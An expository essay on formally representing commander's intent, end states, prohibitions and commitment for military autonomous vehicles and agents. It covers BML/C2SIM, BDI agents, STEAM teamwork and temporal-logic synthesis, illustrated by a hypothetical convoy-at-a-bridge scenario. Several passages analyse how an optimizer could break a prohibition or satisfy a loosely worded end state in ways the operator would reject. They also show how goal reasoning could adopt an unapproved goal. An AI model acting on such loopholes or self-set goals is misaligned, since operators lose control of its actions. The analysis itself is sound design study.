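Norwegian researchers used BML with simulations before applying it to robots. Norway's defense research institute and the Dutch institute TNO worked together on a commercial simulation tool that could execute only its own built-in tasks, while the orders arriving in Coalition BML were for whole companies. *Battle Management Language capable Computer Generated Forces* presents this mismatch as the problem their interface had to solve. In work published in 2019, Norwegian researchers applied BML to an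 uncrewed boat and an off-road ground vehicle, both of which could move to a point, follow a route, patrol and survey an area without help.

The Norwegians ran into a difficulty that the grammar's designers had not emphasized. Their vehicles were partly autonomous, but operators still wanted to give fairly detailed instructions or make small adjustments to what a vehicle was doing. BML was too coarse for this, and the existing standards for remote control were too fine-grained. For example, an operator who sees a drone hovering slightly too far from the bridge should be able to nudge it without writing a new order with a tasker, a taskee and a reason. The researchers put together preliminary solutions and called for a discussion of how to fill the gap.

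### C2SIM today

C2SIM replaced Coalition BML partly because the older standard was too large and too narrow. Its full format was so cumbersome that SISO had to include a light version, and Pullen notes that even the full format covered only maneuver warfare. C2SIM's approach is to standardize a data model, extend it for each new field, and extract only the elements each application needs.

TNO's *C2SIM Specification* describes a standard consisting of a core ontology with a general military extension, and a second standard that adds land operations. A conversion program turns the ontology into a schema, which is a set of rules for the structure of messages. Developers use the schema to generate code and check each message for errors. The long-term aim is for coalition members to be able to connect their command systems and simulations "simply by turning them on and authenticating".

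Engineers who want to use the standard have free tools. OpenC2SIM's *Welcome to the C2SIM Project Home* offers software libraries in Java and C++, and TNO has its own server project. Britain's defense ministry added C2SIM and the land extension to its list of simulation standards in October 2020, according to the *Defence MS Standards Profile*. The tools and the listing make C2SIM easier to adopt for training and planning, but they are not evidence that anyone commands fielded robots with it.

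Robots are less central to C2SIM than they were to the plans for its predecessor, Coalition BML. SISO intended Coalition BML for command systems, simulations and robots, while TNO describes C2SIM as a link between command systems and simulations. NATO's modeling and simulation center has developed a separate extension for autonomous systems, which covers messages between people and simulated or real robots in urban operations. C2SIM specifies the information that systems must exchange but not how they implement it, so whoever connects a vehicle still has to decide, as the Spanish team did for SIMBAD, what the vehicle will do when ordered to seize something.

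## Representing purpose, end state and a commander's preferences

The grammar behind Battle Management Language gives each task a Why, but commander's intent covers a whole operation and has to outlast its tasks. Hieb and Schade (2007), who created the grammar, extended it to intent in *Formalizing command intent through development of a command and control grammar*. They argued that systems could not convey a commander's goals just by exchanging entries from a data model such as JC3IEDM, and wanted a grammar that enforced two linguistic principles, completeness and coherence. In the theory they drew on, Lexical Functional Grammar, a sentence is complete if it has every part its verb requires, so an ambush task must have a target. It is coherent if it has no part the verb can't take, so a rest task can't have a target.

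The rule for commander's intent (CI) has three parts, which match the U.S. Army's definition at the time:

```
CI → (Expanded Purpose) (Key Tasks) [End State]
```

The end state is the easiest of the three for a machine to check. Per Gustavsson, then at Saab, worked with Hieb and others on a larger model that connects the end state to the actions specified in an order.

### From end state to action

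*Formalizing Operations Intent and Effects for Network-Centric Applications* (Gustavsson, Hieb and colleagues, 2009) describes the Operations Intent and Effects Model. In this model, a commander perceives the initial state and forms an intent, which describes an end state. Actions cause effects, effects produce the end state, and an order describes the actions. A planner works backward from the end state to the actions. If an ordered action fails, a machine could also use the model to look up which effect the action was meant to cause and search for another way to cause it.

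Gustavsson (2009), in *An Operational Decision Support Model using BML*, illustrates the model with an operation around Skavsta airport in Sweden. The commander wants the airport working and usable by friendly aircraft, and out of reach of direct fire, surface-to-air missiles and mortars. Gustavsson turns this into reports that the headquarters should be receiving when the operation is over. Slightly shortened, they are:

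```
Status-Report own APOD Operational       SKAVSTA airport  Fact
Status-Report own AirAssets Operational  SKAVSTA airport  Fact
No Event-Report Mortar-Fire              SKAVSTA airport  Fact
```

APOD is the military abbreviation for an airport where forces arrive, and "Fact" means the report is certain. Each line also has a start time and a label. Since BML already had a format for reports, software can compare incoming reports with the ones the commander wants.

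The commander wanted mortars to be unable to affect the airport, but the third line of the translation requires only that there be no reports of mortar fire. That condition would hold if an enemy mortar team were saving its ammunition for the first transport plane, or if nobody were at the airport to report fire. The translation also omits direct fire and missiles, though more lines could restore them.

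To get from the end state to an order, Gustavsson lists actions that might suppress the mortar fire. Each entry has a verb, a target, a unit to carry it out and the likelihood that it will have the desired effect. The target is always the same enemy company:

| Action | By a mechanized infantry company | By two Gripen fighter jets |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy | 60% | 90% |
| Disrupt | 60% | 20% |
| Divert | 40% | 10% |

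On likelihood alone, the commander should send the jets to destroy the company. But Gustavsson adds a fourth part to the rule for intent, called expressives, which records the commander's style. Expressives can cover risk taking, use of force, diplomacy, ethics, norms, experience, creativity and unorthodox behavior. The commander in the example prefers low force, and doctrine classifies disrupting and diverting as less violent than destroying. This preference rules out sending the jets to destroy the company, so the best remaining option is for the infantry to disrupt the enemy, with a likelihood of 60 percent.

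So the preference lowers the chance of success by 30 percentage points if the jets are available and doesn't change it if they are not, because the infantry has the same chance either way. A commander might accept that reduction on a quiet day but not when transport planes are an hour away. The example can't represent this, because it treats "low" as a filter that removes options however much that lowers the chance of success.

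### Where the likelihoods would come from

Gustavsson gives no source for the percentages, and the choice depends on them entirely. Officers could estimate them, but their estimates would differ. Records of past operations would be better evidence, but few armies can have many cases of two jets diverting a mortar company, so the remaining option is simulation. If a simulated attack succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, which is good enough to tell 60 percent from 90. The larger error would come from the simulation's rules. A program like the Spanish gateway, which engaged every enemy near its route, would give a misleading figure for any plan that relied on slipping past them.

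The percentages also apply to single effects. Gustavsson's full end state includes a working harbor and an open supply route to the airport. If each of its three effects depended on one action with a 60 percent chance of success, and the chances were independent, the chance of achieving the full end state would be about 22 percent.

In *How a machine can understand the command intent*, Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025) present a tool that connects a commander's intent to simulation. They expect AI systems to try out many courses of action in a simulator, which requires scoring each outcome by what the commander wants. At present someone has to program that score by hand. The tool takes a commander's free-text statement of intent, shows the commander a visual version to check, much as Sherman restated Grant's aim, and produces a computable measure of effectiveness. Platoon commanders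 from the 11th Airmobile Brigade were pleasantly surprised by how much of the intent it captured. Their reaction suggests that the tool extracts the right information, but it is weak evidence that the resulting score would rank plans as they would.

In March 2009, Gustavsson, Hieb and colleagues offered the Operations Intent and Effects Model as a contribution to Coalition BML and to a standard for describing simulation scenarios, in *Operations Intent and Effects Model and Formalism*. Gustavsson's doctoral thesis, *Modelling, Formalising, and Implementing Intent in Command and Control Systems*, reports demonstrations in which existing command systems and simulators exchanged, displayed and executed the formal intent. In *The Operations Intent and Effects Model* (2013), Gustavsson and Hieb recommended the model for mixed forces of people and robots. The demonstrations show that software can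 process intent in this form, but not that it would then do what the commander wanted.

### Preferences measured in drone crews

Gustavsson's commander has a fixed style that somebody writes down in advance. Michael Schneider, a civilian researcher with the U.S. Air Force, instead asked whether software could infer an operator's preferences during a mission. Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, separates why an operator wants something, what the operator wants done, and how the operator wants it done. Operationalized Intent covers only the how. Schneider assumes that the operator will keep giving tasks directly and that the why is generally irrelevant to current software agents. This is reasonable while the radio works, but it leaves out the why, which the team at the bridge needs most.

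The representation consists of a ranked list of quality goals and a list of execution constraints. The software can sacrifice a quality goal, such as maximizing time on station, when other goals matter more. A constraint is a limit whose status is normal, enforced (currently restricting the system) or overridden. An operator can override only soft constraints, such as a minimum safe altitude, which an aircraft must break to land.

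"Operate safely" fits neither list because it is too vague for software to compute and nobody would accept trading it away. Schneider splits it into a constraint never to exceed critical thresholds and a quality goal to avoid operating outside the normal range.

To study operators' priorities, Schneider recruited four pilots and three sensor operators from a squadron in Michigan, with an average of almost 1,500 flight hours on remotely piloted aircraft. Each flew three simulated missions. In one, the aircraft escorted a convoy, briefly lost its link to the ground station, and then followed the convoy into a firefight. The experimenters paused each mission five to seven times and asked the operator to rank nine quality goals.

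Schneider compared rankings with a measure called divergence. For each goal, one takes the difference between its positions in the two rankings, A and B, and then adds up the differences and scales the total:

```
divergence = 2 × Σ |rank in A − rank in B| / (n² − (n mod 2))
```

With nine goals, the denominator is 80. Identical rankings score 0, and the maximum is 1. Swapping two neighboring goals gives 0.05, and swapping the first and last gives 0.4. Two random rankings differ by about 0.67 on average.

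Every operator's priorities shifted a great deal within every mission, with the two most different rankings more than 0.4 apart. This is evidence against recording a commander's style once and applying it for a whole operation, although a trait such as willingness to use force may change less than the goals Schneider studied.

The operators also disagreed with one another. Schneider compared their rankings at 19 points where they faced similar situations. The rankings were usually closer than chance would produce, but at 12 of the 19 points the typical gap between two operators' rankings was significantly above 0.4. Some of this is noise, because Schneider had told them to put irrelevant goals at the bottom in any order. If five of the nine goals were irrelevant, ordering those five randomly would add about 0.2 to the gap. Even so, experienced people from one squadron seem to have had quite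 different priorities.

Schneider then used an existing ranking algorithm to estimate the operators' priorities from data and described its accuracy as "heuristically acceptable". A single model for all operators can't match each of them closely when they disagree this much. A closer match would require learning about individuals, as researchers have since tried to do by fitting language models to particular decision-makers. The study's missions were also short and began with a full tank, so maximizing time on station came first in only one ranking. It would probably matter more on a real ten-hour patrol.

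### Limits and authority

A machine given the desired end state and the operator's priorities also needs to be told what it is allowed to do in pursuing them. In *Construal level theory in the design of informational systems*, McDermott and Folds (2022) propose a language for this called RECITAL (Rules of Engagement, Commander's Intent, and Transfer of Authority Language). They argue that organizations nearly always send these three kinds of information separately, and that this often causes failures. Their representation of intent builds on Gustavsson's categories, including expressives.

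Their main example is a drone that finds and destroys sea mines near a politically sensitive keep-out zone. It detects a suspected mine close to the boundary. Neither its map nor the local operator's is precise enough to show which side the mine is on, and the drone destroys it. More accurate satellite data, which nobody consulted, place the mine inside the zone, and its destruction causes an international incident. With RECITAL, uncertainty about the boundary would trigger an alert to the operator, and the drone would hand back control for that part of the mission.

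McDermott and Folds also want to let each user choose how much detail to see, from a ten-second summary to complete logs. In their demonstration, the shortest summary gives the drone's task and the ban on entering the zone. The purpose, reducing the threat from mines and keeping sea lanes open, appears only at the second level of detail.

RECITAL is a conceptual model with a simple demonstration interface, and McDermott and Folds do not report testing whether it prevents errors. Its treatment of authority would help at the bridge if the operator had specified before the mission that the vehicles could move their cameras anywhere south of the river but could not redirect the convoy. However, the vehicles could hand back control only if they could reach someone by radio.

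### The bridge order as an end state

In Gustavsson's style, with invented names and a simplified format, the purpose of the bridge order becomes:

```
[End State] Status-Report own Convoy1 located North_Bank  by 06:00 Fact
[End State] Status-Report own Convoy1 Operational         by 06:00 Fact
```

Software can check both lines. Neither mentions the bridge, so using the ford no longer departs from the order. But these lines alone would not send a drone to the ford. The convoy is not yet on the north bank at 05:05, with the bridge standing, or at 05:15, with the bridge gone, so the check gives the same result both times. To detect the problem, the software has to predict whether the end state will come about, which requires a table of actions and likelihoods like the one for the mortars.

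Suppose that staying at the bridge has a 5 percent chance of success, because the convoy might find the ford by itself. The alternative is to send one drone to the ford and the other to find the operator. This works if the second drone reaches the operator (80 percent), the convoy changes its route in time (70 percent) and the ford can carry the trucks (80 percent). Multiplying these invented figures gives about a 45 percent chance of success, so the team should leave the bridge.

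By the same arithmetic, a plan that breaks the order would score higher than one that obeys it. If the drone at the ford crossed the river to inspect the exit and pick the firmest track, the last figure might rise to 90 percent and the total to 50 percent. A program that only maximized the chance of reaching the end state would therefore send the drone north. The prohibition has to be a separate condition that removes such plans before the program compares the rest.

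The wording of the end state matters just as much. Each condition below looks reasonable, and each would accept an outcome that the operator would consider a failure:

| End-state condition | An outcome that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| No report of a lost truck by 06:00 | Trucks sink, and nobody has a working radio to report it |
| Convoy1 north of the river by 06:00 | The lead truck, which carries the position tracker, crosses alone |
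| Every truck north of the river by 06:00 | All the trucks cross, but water ruins the supplies |
| Every truck north of the river and running by 06:00 | The trucks cross under fire, and several drivers are wounded |

Tolk and colleagues recommend stating end states to avoid, such as friendly casualties above a set threshold, as well as end states to reach. An end state to reach is still needed because a convoy could avoid sinking by never leaving its depot. The threshold is also needed because a program that had to rule out any chance of losing a truck would never let the convoy cross.

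The deadline causes a different problem. Suppose the convoy is waiting at the ford at 05:50. It can spend half an hour marking a safe path and cross at 06:20, or drive straight in with a 10 percent chance that every truck gets across by 06:00. Marking the path rules out meeting the end state, so a program that scores only the end state will recommend driving in. Ranking "keep the trucks intact" above "be on time" would correct this case, but a ranking doesn't specify how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk.

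Numerical values can express how strongly a commander prefers one outcome to another. Suppose an intact convoy that arrives on time is worth 1, an intact convoy that arrives late is worth 0.7, and a convoy that loses trucks is worth 0. With a 10 percent chance of a quick crossing, driving in is worth 0.1 and waiting is worth 0.7, so the program should recommend waiting unless that chance exceeds 70 percent. If the trucks carry blood for a field hospital that will run out at six, a late arrival might be worth only 0.05, and driving in is better even at 10 percent. The operator could add such a value to the order in a single line, but would have to decide before the mission how bad it is for the convoy to be late.

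## Belief-desire-intention agents: when to keep a plan and when to drop it

A team that can score plans against an end state must also decide when to score them again. The drones at the bridge would do little else if they recalculated after every passing car, but without ever recalculating, they would keep filming until 06:00 even if only rubble was left. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are programs designed to handle this choice. Their design draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in a 1987 book that an intention is a commitment and not just a mixture of beliefs and wants. For example, someone can want both to visit a sister on Saturday and to stay home and finish a report. Once they decide on the visit, they stop weighing the two, look up trains, and turn down invitations that clash with the trip. Because people have limited time to think, settling a question and leaving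 it settled is useful in itself.

An intention in this sense is the plan that the agent has committed to. It differs from commander's intent, which belongs to someone else. A drone can be firmly committed to watching the bridge while its software contains nothing about why the operator wants it watched.

### The interpreter loop

In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) use air traffic control to give engineering reasons for the three parts. A control system gets wind readings from only some aircraft, at some places and times, so it has to store a picture of everything else, and these stored data are its beliefs. Its desires are its objectives, which may conflict. For example, landing one flight at 19:00 may conflict with getting as many aircraft as possible onto the runway.

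A BDI agent stores its current choice as an intention and keeps to it between reviews, because the two obvious alternatives work badly. Classical decision theory requires a new calculation whenever the world changes, and the world may change again before the calculation ends. An ordinary program runs to completion once it starts, even if its plan stops making sense halfway through.

The agent gets its options from a plan library, which people write in advance. Each plan has a trigger, a precondition and a body of actions and subgoals. Slightly simplified, the agent repeats this loop:

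1. Read new events and update beliefs.
2. Find the plans whose trigger matches an event and whose precondition holds.
3. Choose among them and add the choice to the intentions.
4. Carry out the next step of an intention.
5. Drop any goal that it has achieved or that has become impossible.

Rao and Georgeff keep the loop fast by limiting beliefs to plain facts about the present, with no "either/or" or "if/then" statements. A drone could store "the bridge has collapsed", but not "the ford is either shallow or recently flooded". A full logical reasoner could handle the second statement, but nobody could predict how long it would take.

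Subgoals make a plan library more compact than a table of situations and responses. If a plan has four subgoals and the library has three plans for each, programmers write 13 plans in total, and the agent can combine them in 81 ways. Programmers can also add a plan for a new situation without changing the old ones.

### The loop at the bridge

Two plans, in an invented notation, are enough to show how the loop would handle the bridge:

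```
watch_site     trigger:   new goal "watch Site"
               requires:  Site visible from the south bank
               body:      go to a viewpoint; film Site until 06:00

find_crossing  trigger:   event "Bridge collapsed"
               requires:  a convoy needs Bridge
               body:      search the south bank for a ford;
                          drop "watch Bridge"; add goal "watch Ford"
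```

The order gives each drone the goal of watching the bridge. Only the `watch_site` plan matches that goal, so the drone adopts it and carries out one step per cycle. The loss of radio contact at 05:10 matches no trigger, so it changes nothing. When the camera software reports the collapse, `find_crossing` matches. Its precondition holds if someone has loaded the fact that a convoy needs the bridge. If so, the drone searches, finds the ford and adds the goal of watching it, which `watch_site` can handle without new code.

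Without `find_crossing`, the same drone would keep filming. Step 5 wouldn't help, because the watch isn't finished, and it isn't impossible either, since the rubble is in full view.

### Three kinds of commitment

Rao and Georgeff leave it to the user to choose how stubborn an agent should be, and they describe three settings:

| Commitment | What can end an intention early | At the bridge |
|---|---|---|
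| Blind | Nothing; the agent rejects any belief or desire that conflicts with it | Films until 06:00, even in fog |
| Single-minded | A change in beliefs about whether it can succeed | Leaves if fog hides the site, but not because of the collapse |
| Open-minded | A change in beliefs or in desires | Leaves if it no longer has any desire that the watch serves |

The air traffic system OASIS ran up to 80 agents at once in trials with live radar data at Sydney airport. The agent that decided the landing order was single-minded, meaning it kept its sequence until every aircraft had landed or the next one could no longer land at its assigned time. It did not recalculate when the wind shifted if every aircraft could still land on schedule, although decision theory would have required it to.

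Single-minded commitment suits a landing sequence because the reason for landing seldom disappears while the sequence is still feasible. The team at the bridge needs open-minded commitment because its reason for watching does disappear while the watch is still feasible. But an open-minded agent can drop the watch only if its desires include the convoy's safe crossing and its software records that the watch serves that desire. If "watch the bridge" is its topmost goal, no change in the world will lead the agent to drop it, and only the operator, who is out of contact, can withdraw it.

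### How often to reconsider

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, measured how an agent's commitment to its plans affects its performance. Their agents moved around a simulated grid where holes appeared and vanished, and scored by reaching holes before they vanished. Bold agents finished their current plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. When the grid changed slowly, the bold agents did better because the cautious ones spent time rethinking plans that were still good. When it changed quickly, the cautious agents did better because they abandoned holes that had vanished and noticed new ones. Bold agents also improved if they reconsidered after particular events, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for.

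A rough calculation shows why the rate of change matters. Suppose each review takes *c* seconds, the agent does one every *t* seconds, and something that spoils its plan happens every *T* seconds on average. Reviews take up a share *c/t* of its time. A spoiled plan runs for *t/2* seconds on average before the next review, which wastes a further share of about *t/2T*. The total is smallest when

```
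t = √(2cT)
```

If a review takes five seconds and changes in the world spoil a plan every 1,000 seconds, the agent should review its plan every 100 seconds, and it loses about 10 percent of its time. If the world changes four times as fast, the agent should review twice as often, and the loss doubles to 20 percent.

The formula treats all surprises alike, and a vehicle can do better by reconsidering only after the ones that matter. It should review its plan if a bridge collapses, but probably not if a car stalls. Someone has to know the purpose of the watch to decide which events matter. In Kinny and Georgeff's grid, the purpose was always to score, so the relevant events were obvious.

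### Simulated pilots

Most military experience with these agents comes from simulation. In *The Potential for Intelligent Software Agents in Defence Simulation*, Lucas and Goss (1999) trace the software from the Procedural Reasoning System of the 1980s, through an Australian successor, dMARS, to JACK, a commercial product from Lucas's company, Agent Oriented Software. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation (DSTO) used such agents as pilots in SWARMM, a simulation of air missions. Lucas and Goss call SWARMM the first application to put BDI agents in teams.

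The clearest measured benefit of BDI plans was easier maintenance. Rao and Georgeff report that an air-combat simulation first encoded its pilots' reasoning as FORTRAN rules, and a change of tactics took two months. After the developers replaced the rules with BDI plans, such a change took less than a day. Wallis, Rönnquist and colleagues (2002), in *The automated wingman*, wanted to bring the same advantage to uncrewed aircraft, so that pilots could direct them in familiar tactical terms.

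DSTO kept using this approach. *Simulating Fighter Pilots* (Heinze, Papasimeon and colleagues, 2008) describes an agent program that began in 1990 and produced a series of simulations for operational use. Such long use suggests that analysts found the agents useful. However, a simulated pilot only needs to act as a real one plausibly would, which is not enough for a drone that has to make the right decision. CoJACK, a later extension of JACK, makes simulated soldiers more realistic by adding human weaknesses such as forgetting and fatigue, which would impair a robot's performance.

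American researchers built similar pilots with Soar, a rule-based architecture that also works through hierarchies of goals and plans. According to *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation*, their system, TacAir-Soar, could fly most of the missions that the U.S. military flies in fixed-wing aircraft. Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison report in *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises* that TacAir-Soar aircraft flew more than 200 sorties in five days during the RoadRunner exercise in July 1998, alongside human trainees in simulators. Many of these sorties were to bomb airfields or suppress air defenses.

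For the first two days, the aircraft flown by the TacAir-Soar software shot down more enemy aircraft than the trainees did, but they were too busy fighting to carry out their own missions. When their escorts failed to protect them, they had to fight their way toward their targets. If the aircraft sent to suppress the air defenses never got there, ground fire was likely to destroy the bombers behind them. By the end of the week, the TacAir-Soar aircraft nearly always reached their targets because the trainees had become better at protecting them.

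It is hard to say whether the software chose wrongly, because an aircraft that ignores an attacker may also fail to reach its target. But a commander might have preferred to lose one aircraft if the rest of the strike got through, and reacting to each threat as it comes up doesn't account for that tradeoff.

In the Coyote demonstration the same year, a TacAir-Soar wingman drifted out of sight of its human leader, who told it to turn to heading 270. The wingman held its course and asked the leader to authenticate the order, since theater procedures required it to verify unknown directives. It turned as soon as the pilot gave the right code. The developers were able to encode this piece of implicit intent because they could copy it from an explicit procedure.

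### A choice between two waypoints

In about 2004, JACK flew a real aircraft, a 5 kg Codarra Avatar, while running on a handheld computer connected to its autopilot. Flight International reported that the test was on a 2 km course at an Australian Army range north of Melbourne. The aircraft could fly via either of two waypoints, one about 500 meters east of its original track and the other about 500 meters west. JACK used wind readings and flight performance data to choose the quicker route.

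Nichols reported in Flight Daily News that the company called the flight the world's first truly autonomous one under an intelligent agent. Nichols added that such agents could handle a lost radio link or poor visibility by consulting built-in contingency plans. The flight tested a much narrower ability, which was choosing between two routes that people had supplied toward a goal that never changed.

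*Experiences with the design and implementation of an agent-based autonomous UAV controller* (Karim and Heinze, 2005) compared two ways of adding autonomous control to an existing aircraft, one of which was to have an agent layer above the flight control system run the mission. *An Agent-oriented Ground Vehicle's Automation using Jason* later criticized Karim and Heinze's Avatar system because it could not work with other uncrewed aircraft and still needed a person to control it for part of the flight.

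The Engineer's *Autonomy at Qinetiq* describes a trial by the British company QinetiQ in which an operator directed a converted BAC 1-11 airliner and several simulated aircraft in a mock attack on a moving target. The operator gave strategic-level instructions, and agent software organized the aircraft. Only one aircraft was real, so the trial could not show how a team copes when its members lose contact with one another.

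### Teams that fall apart

The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque used driving to distinguish teamwork from coordination. Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate by obeying signals without being a team, whereas drivers in a convoy are a team because they share a goal and have obligations to one another.

Simulated helicopter pilots at the University of Southern California showed what happens without those obligations. Milind Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* lists nine breakdowns from demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996. The programmers had given each pilot detailed coordination plans, which worked with two or three helicopters and failed as the missions grew. These are four of the nine, with the outcome after Tambe rebuilt the agents:

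| What went wrong | After the change |
|---|---|
| The commander broke off a fight and flew home alone, leaving the others behind | The commander first tells the others that the engagement is over |
| The only scout crashed into a hillside, and the company waited forever for its report | The company concludes that the mission has failed and goes home |
| The orders assigned nobody to scout, and everyone waited | Another subteam takes over the scouting |
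| One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without saying so, and the company planned a detour around it | The pilot reports that the detour is unnecessary |

The team first added a special plan for each failure, but new failures kept appearing. Tambe then wrote STEAM, a general model of teamwork that uses Cohen and Levesque's theory of joint intentions. Its roughly 300 rules are not specific to helicopters.

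In that theory, a team has a joint persistent goal to achieve *p*, relative to a reason *q*, if three conditions hold:

1. All members mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
2. All members mutually know that they want *p* to become true.
3. Until they mutually know that *p* is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, each member either keeps pursuing it or, having privately found out that it is over, is committed to making sure the others know.

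A goal is irrelevant when *q* is false. *q* can therefore represent the reason for a task, which a plain BDI goal leaves out. At the bridge, *p* could be "the bridge is under watch until 06:00" and *q* "the convoy will cross by this bridge". A drone that sees the bridge has collapsed learns that *q* is false. It may then stop watching, but it has to tell the other drone and the robot first, so it can't leave the robot behind as the helicopter commander did.

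If the designers count the convoy as a member of the team for the goal of crossing by the bridge, the rule also requires the drone to tell the convoy that the crossing has become impossible. Nobody needs to write "warn the convoy if the bridge is down", because the warning follows from a general duty to teammates. The designers still have to list the convoy as a member and fill in *q* correctly, since the operator's order does neither explicitly.

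Telling everyone everything has a cost too, especially where an enemy may be listening. STEAM sends a message only if the expected cost of silence is higher than the cost of sending:

```
chance that teammates don't know × cost of the resulting confusion > cost of the message
```

Suppose confusion carries a penalty of 100 and sending a message carries a penalty of 10. If there is a 90 percent chance that the robot hasn't seen the collapse, the drone should report it, because the expected penalty for staying silent is 90. If the robot is parked beside the bridge and the chance is 5 percent, the expected penalty is only 5, so the drone should stay silent.

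Tambe compared this rule with two simpler ones in a four-helicopter attack mission under six sets of conditions, which varied the radio channels, visibility and the penalty for communicating. Teams that followed the rule completed the mission every time. Cautious teams, which always communicated, also completed it every time but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages, and with more than six helicopters their simulation could not run in real time. Reckless teams, which rarely communicated, got stuck on the way to the battle even in normal conditions. In a separate transport mission, a reckless team needed only one or two messages until Tambe made the transports arrive late.

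This is good evidence that a general model copes better than case-by-case plans. The model also saved work, since Tambe estimated that 17 team activities would otherwise have needed 51 communication routines, not counting rules about when to stay silent. The nine repaired failures are weaker evidence because Tambe designed STEAM with those failures in mind. After the scout crashed, the repair was to go home, which may not be what a commander would want.

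Unreliable radio remains a problem for the theory itself, because the theory requires mutual belief. If a drone tells the robot about the collapse, the drone needs an acknowledgment to know that the message arrived. The robot then doesn't know whether its acknowledgment arrived, and so on. No fixed number of messages over a link that may fail can establish mutual belief. STEAM's leader repeats a message if no reply comes within a time limit, which is sensible in practice, but Tambe left the general problem for later work.

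### Forming a new goal

A plan library gives an agent ways to pursue its existing goals, while goal reasoning handles cases where a goal itself no longer fits. Researchers at the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory developed a version called goal-driven autonomy around 2010 and tried it in a Navy strategy simulation. The agent compares what it expected with what it observes, looks for an explanation of any discrepancy, forms a goal in response, and decides which of its goals to pursue now.

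The drone expected a road surface at the bridge but detects water. Its next step should depend partly on why the bridge collapsed. If a flood brought it down, the ford is probably getting deeper, and the drone should measure the depth soon and repeatedly. If somebody blew it up, they may be waiting at the ford, and the drone should search the trees before it checks the water. A plan triggered by "bridge collapsed" would start the same search in both cases.

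Of these methods, goal reasoning comes closest to what armies expect of a subordinate whose task has become pointless. It is also the riskiest, because the agent can give itself a goal that nobody approved. "Find another crossing" clearly serves the purpose of the order, but "clear the ford of whoever is near it" might also serve it and would appall the operator. The agent must therefore check each new goal against the commander's end state and prohibitions before acting on it, which requires giving it the end state as well as the task.

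### Plans nobody wrote

In *An Intelligent Interface-Agent Framework for Supervisory Command and Control* (2004), Wood, Zaientz and colleagues worked on software to help one commander direct both people and robots. They observed, as Tolk and colleagues did later, that people have to spell out for a machine the details that a human subordinate would fill in. With a plan library, people spell out those details before the mission, so how well the vehicle copes depends on how resourceful they were when they wrote the plans.

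The usual answer is to add a planner, a program that assembles new plans from descriptions of basic actions when no stored plan applies. *Planning in BDI agents* surveys many ways to do this. A planner could work out a search of the south bank that nobody had written. But it plans toward the goal it has, so if that goal is to watch the bridge, even a perfect planner will look for better ways to watch it after the bridge has been reduced to rubble.

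Lucas and Goss recommend prewritten plans for critical operations because such plans make behavior predictable. A fixed library is also easier to verify. Rao and Georgeff had already verified some properties of BDI agents using model checking, which searches a model of a system's possible behavior for violations of a rule. Researchers in Britain later used it to check agent programs, including one that replaced an aircraft's pilot, against a few of the rules of the air. For the bridge team, such a check might show that no combination of stored plans sends a vehicle north of the river, if the model of the vehicles and the map is accurate.

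Some recent designs use a language model as the planner. The model drafts a plan for an event that the library doesn't cover, or matches a report such as "the deck has fallen in" to the known event "bridge collapsed". The BDI program still stores the team's commitments and tests preconditions. This could let a vehicle handle more unexpected events, but the engineers who checked the library would not have checked a plan drafted at 05:15. The vehicle, unable to reach anyone by radio, would have to test the draft against the river boundary by itself.

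## Temporal logic: from a mission formula to a robot controller

A vehicle can test a new plan against the river boundary only if its software contains the boundary as a precise rule. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for such rules. It adds statements about time to the "and", "or", "not" and "if" of ordinary logic. *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) cites surveys in which LTL was the most common logic for robot requirements.

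Engineers can check a finished program against an LTL formula, or have a monitor enforce the formula while the program runs. They can also use synthesis to build a controller automatically from the formula, without writing a plan library. They state what must hold and what they assume about the world, and an algorithm either produces a controller that provably satisfies the formula or shows that none exists.

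### The bridge order as formulas

The smallest parts of a formula are propositions, such as "the drone is north of the river", which are true or false at each step. Four operators relate propositions over time. In the examples, the arrow means "if … then".

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always p | p holds at every step | always (not north) |
| eventually p | p holds now or at some later step | eventually convoy_across |
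| next p | p holds at the following step | at_bridge → next (at_bridge or on_road) |
| p until q | q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it | filming until six |

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) treats only "next" and "until" as basic temporal operators. It defines "eventually p" as "true until p" and "always p" as "not eventually not p".

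A first attempt at one drone's orders might be:

```
1. always (not north)
2. filming_bridge until six
3. always (collapsed → eventually at_ford)
```

LTL counts steps and has no clock, so "six" is a proposition that the drone's own clock switches to true at 06:00.

The three lines look reasonable, but a drone could satisfy all of them by filming the rubble until 06:00 and then flying to the ford. Line 2 makes no exception for a collapse, and "eventually" sets no deadline. If line 2 becomes "filming_bridge until (six or collapsed)", the drone may leave early but still has no reason to hurry. The engineers could replace line 3 with a stricter one:

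```
always ((collapsed and not six) → ((not six) until at_ford))
```

The formula requires the drone to reach the ford by 06:00. But if the bridge collapses at 05:59, the drone can't get there in time, so no controller can satisfy the formula in every case. The engineers would have to assume that the bridge won't collapse that late.

### A game against the environment

Synthesis treats a mission as a game the robot plays against its environment, which includes everything the robot doesn't control, such as the weather, the bridge and other people. At each step the environment's move sets the sensor readings, and then the robot moves. The robot wins if the formula comes out true whatever the environment does, so the algorithm has to cover the worst case.

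The algorithm works backward from the goal. Suppose the ground robot has to reach the ford by a road that cattle can block at any step. The algorithm starts with the set of situations in which the robot is at the ford. It adds every situation from which the robot can enter that set in one move, no matter what the cattle do, and repeats this until the set stops growing. If the starting situation is in the final set, the robot can reach the ford whatever the cattle do, and the moves the algorithm found are its strategy.

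Here the starting state is never added to the set, because the cattle might block the road forever. If the engineers assume that the road clears again and again, the robot can win by waiting beside it and setting off when it clears.

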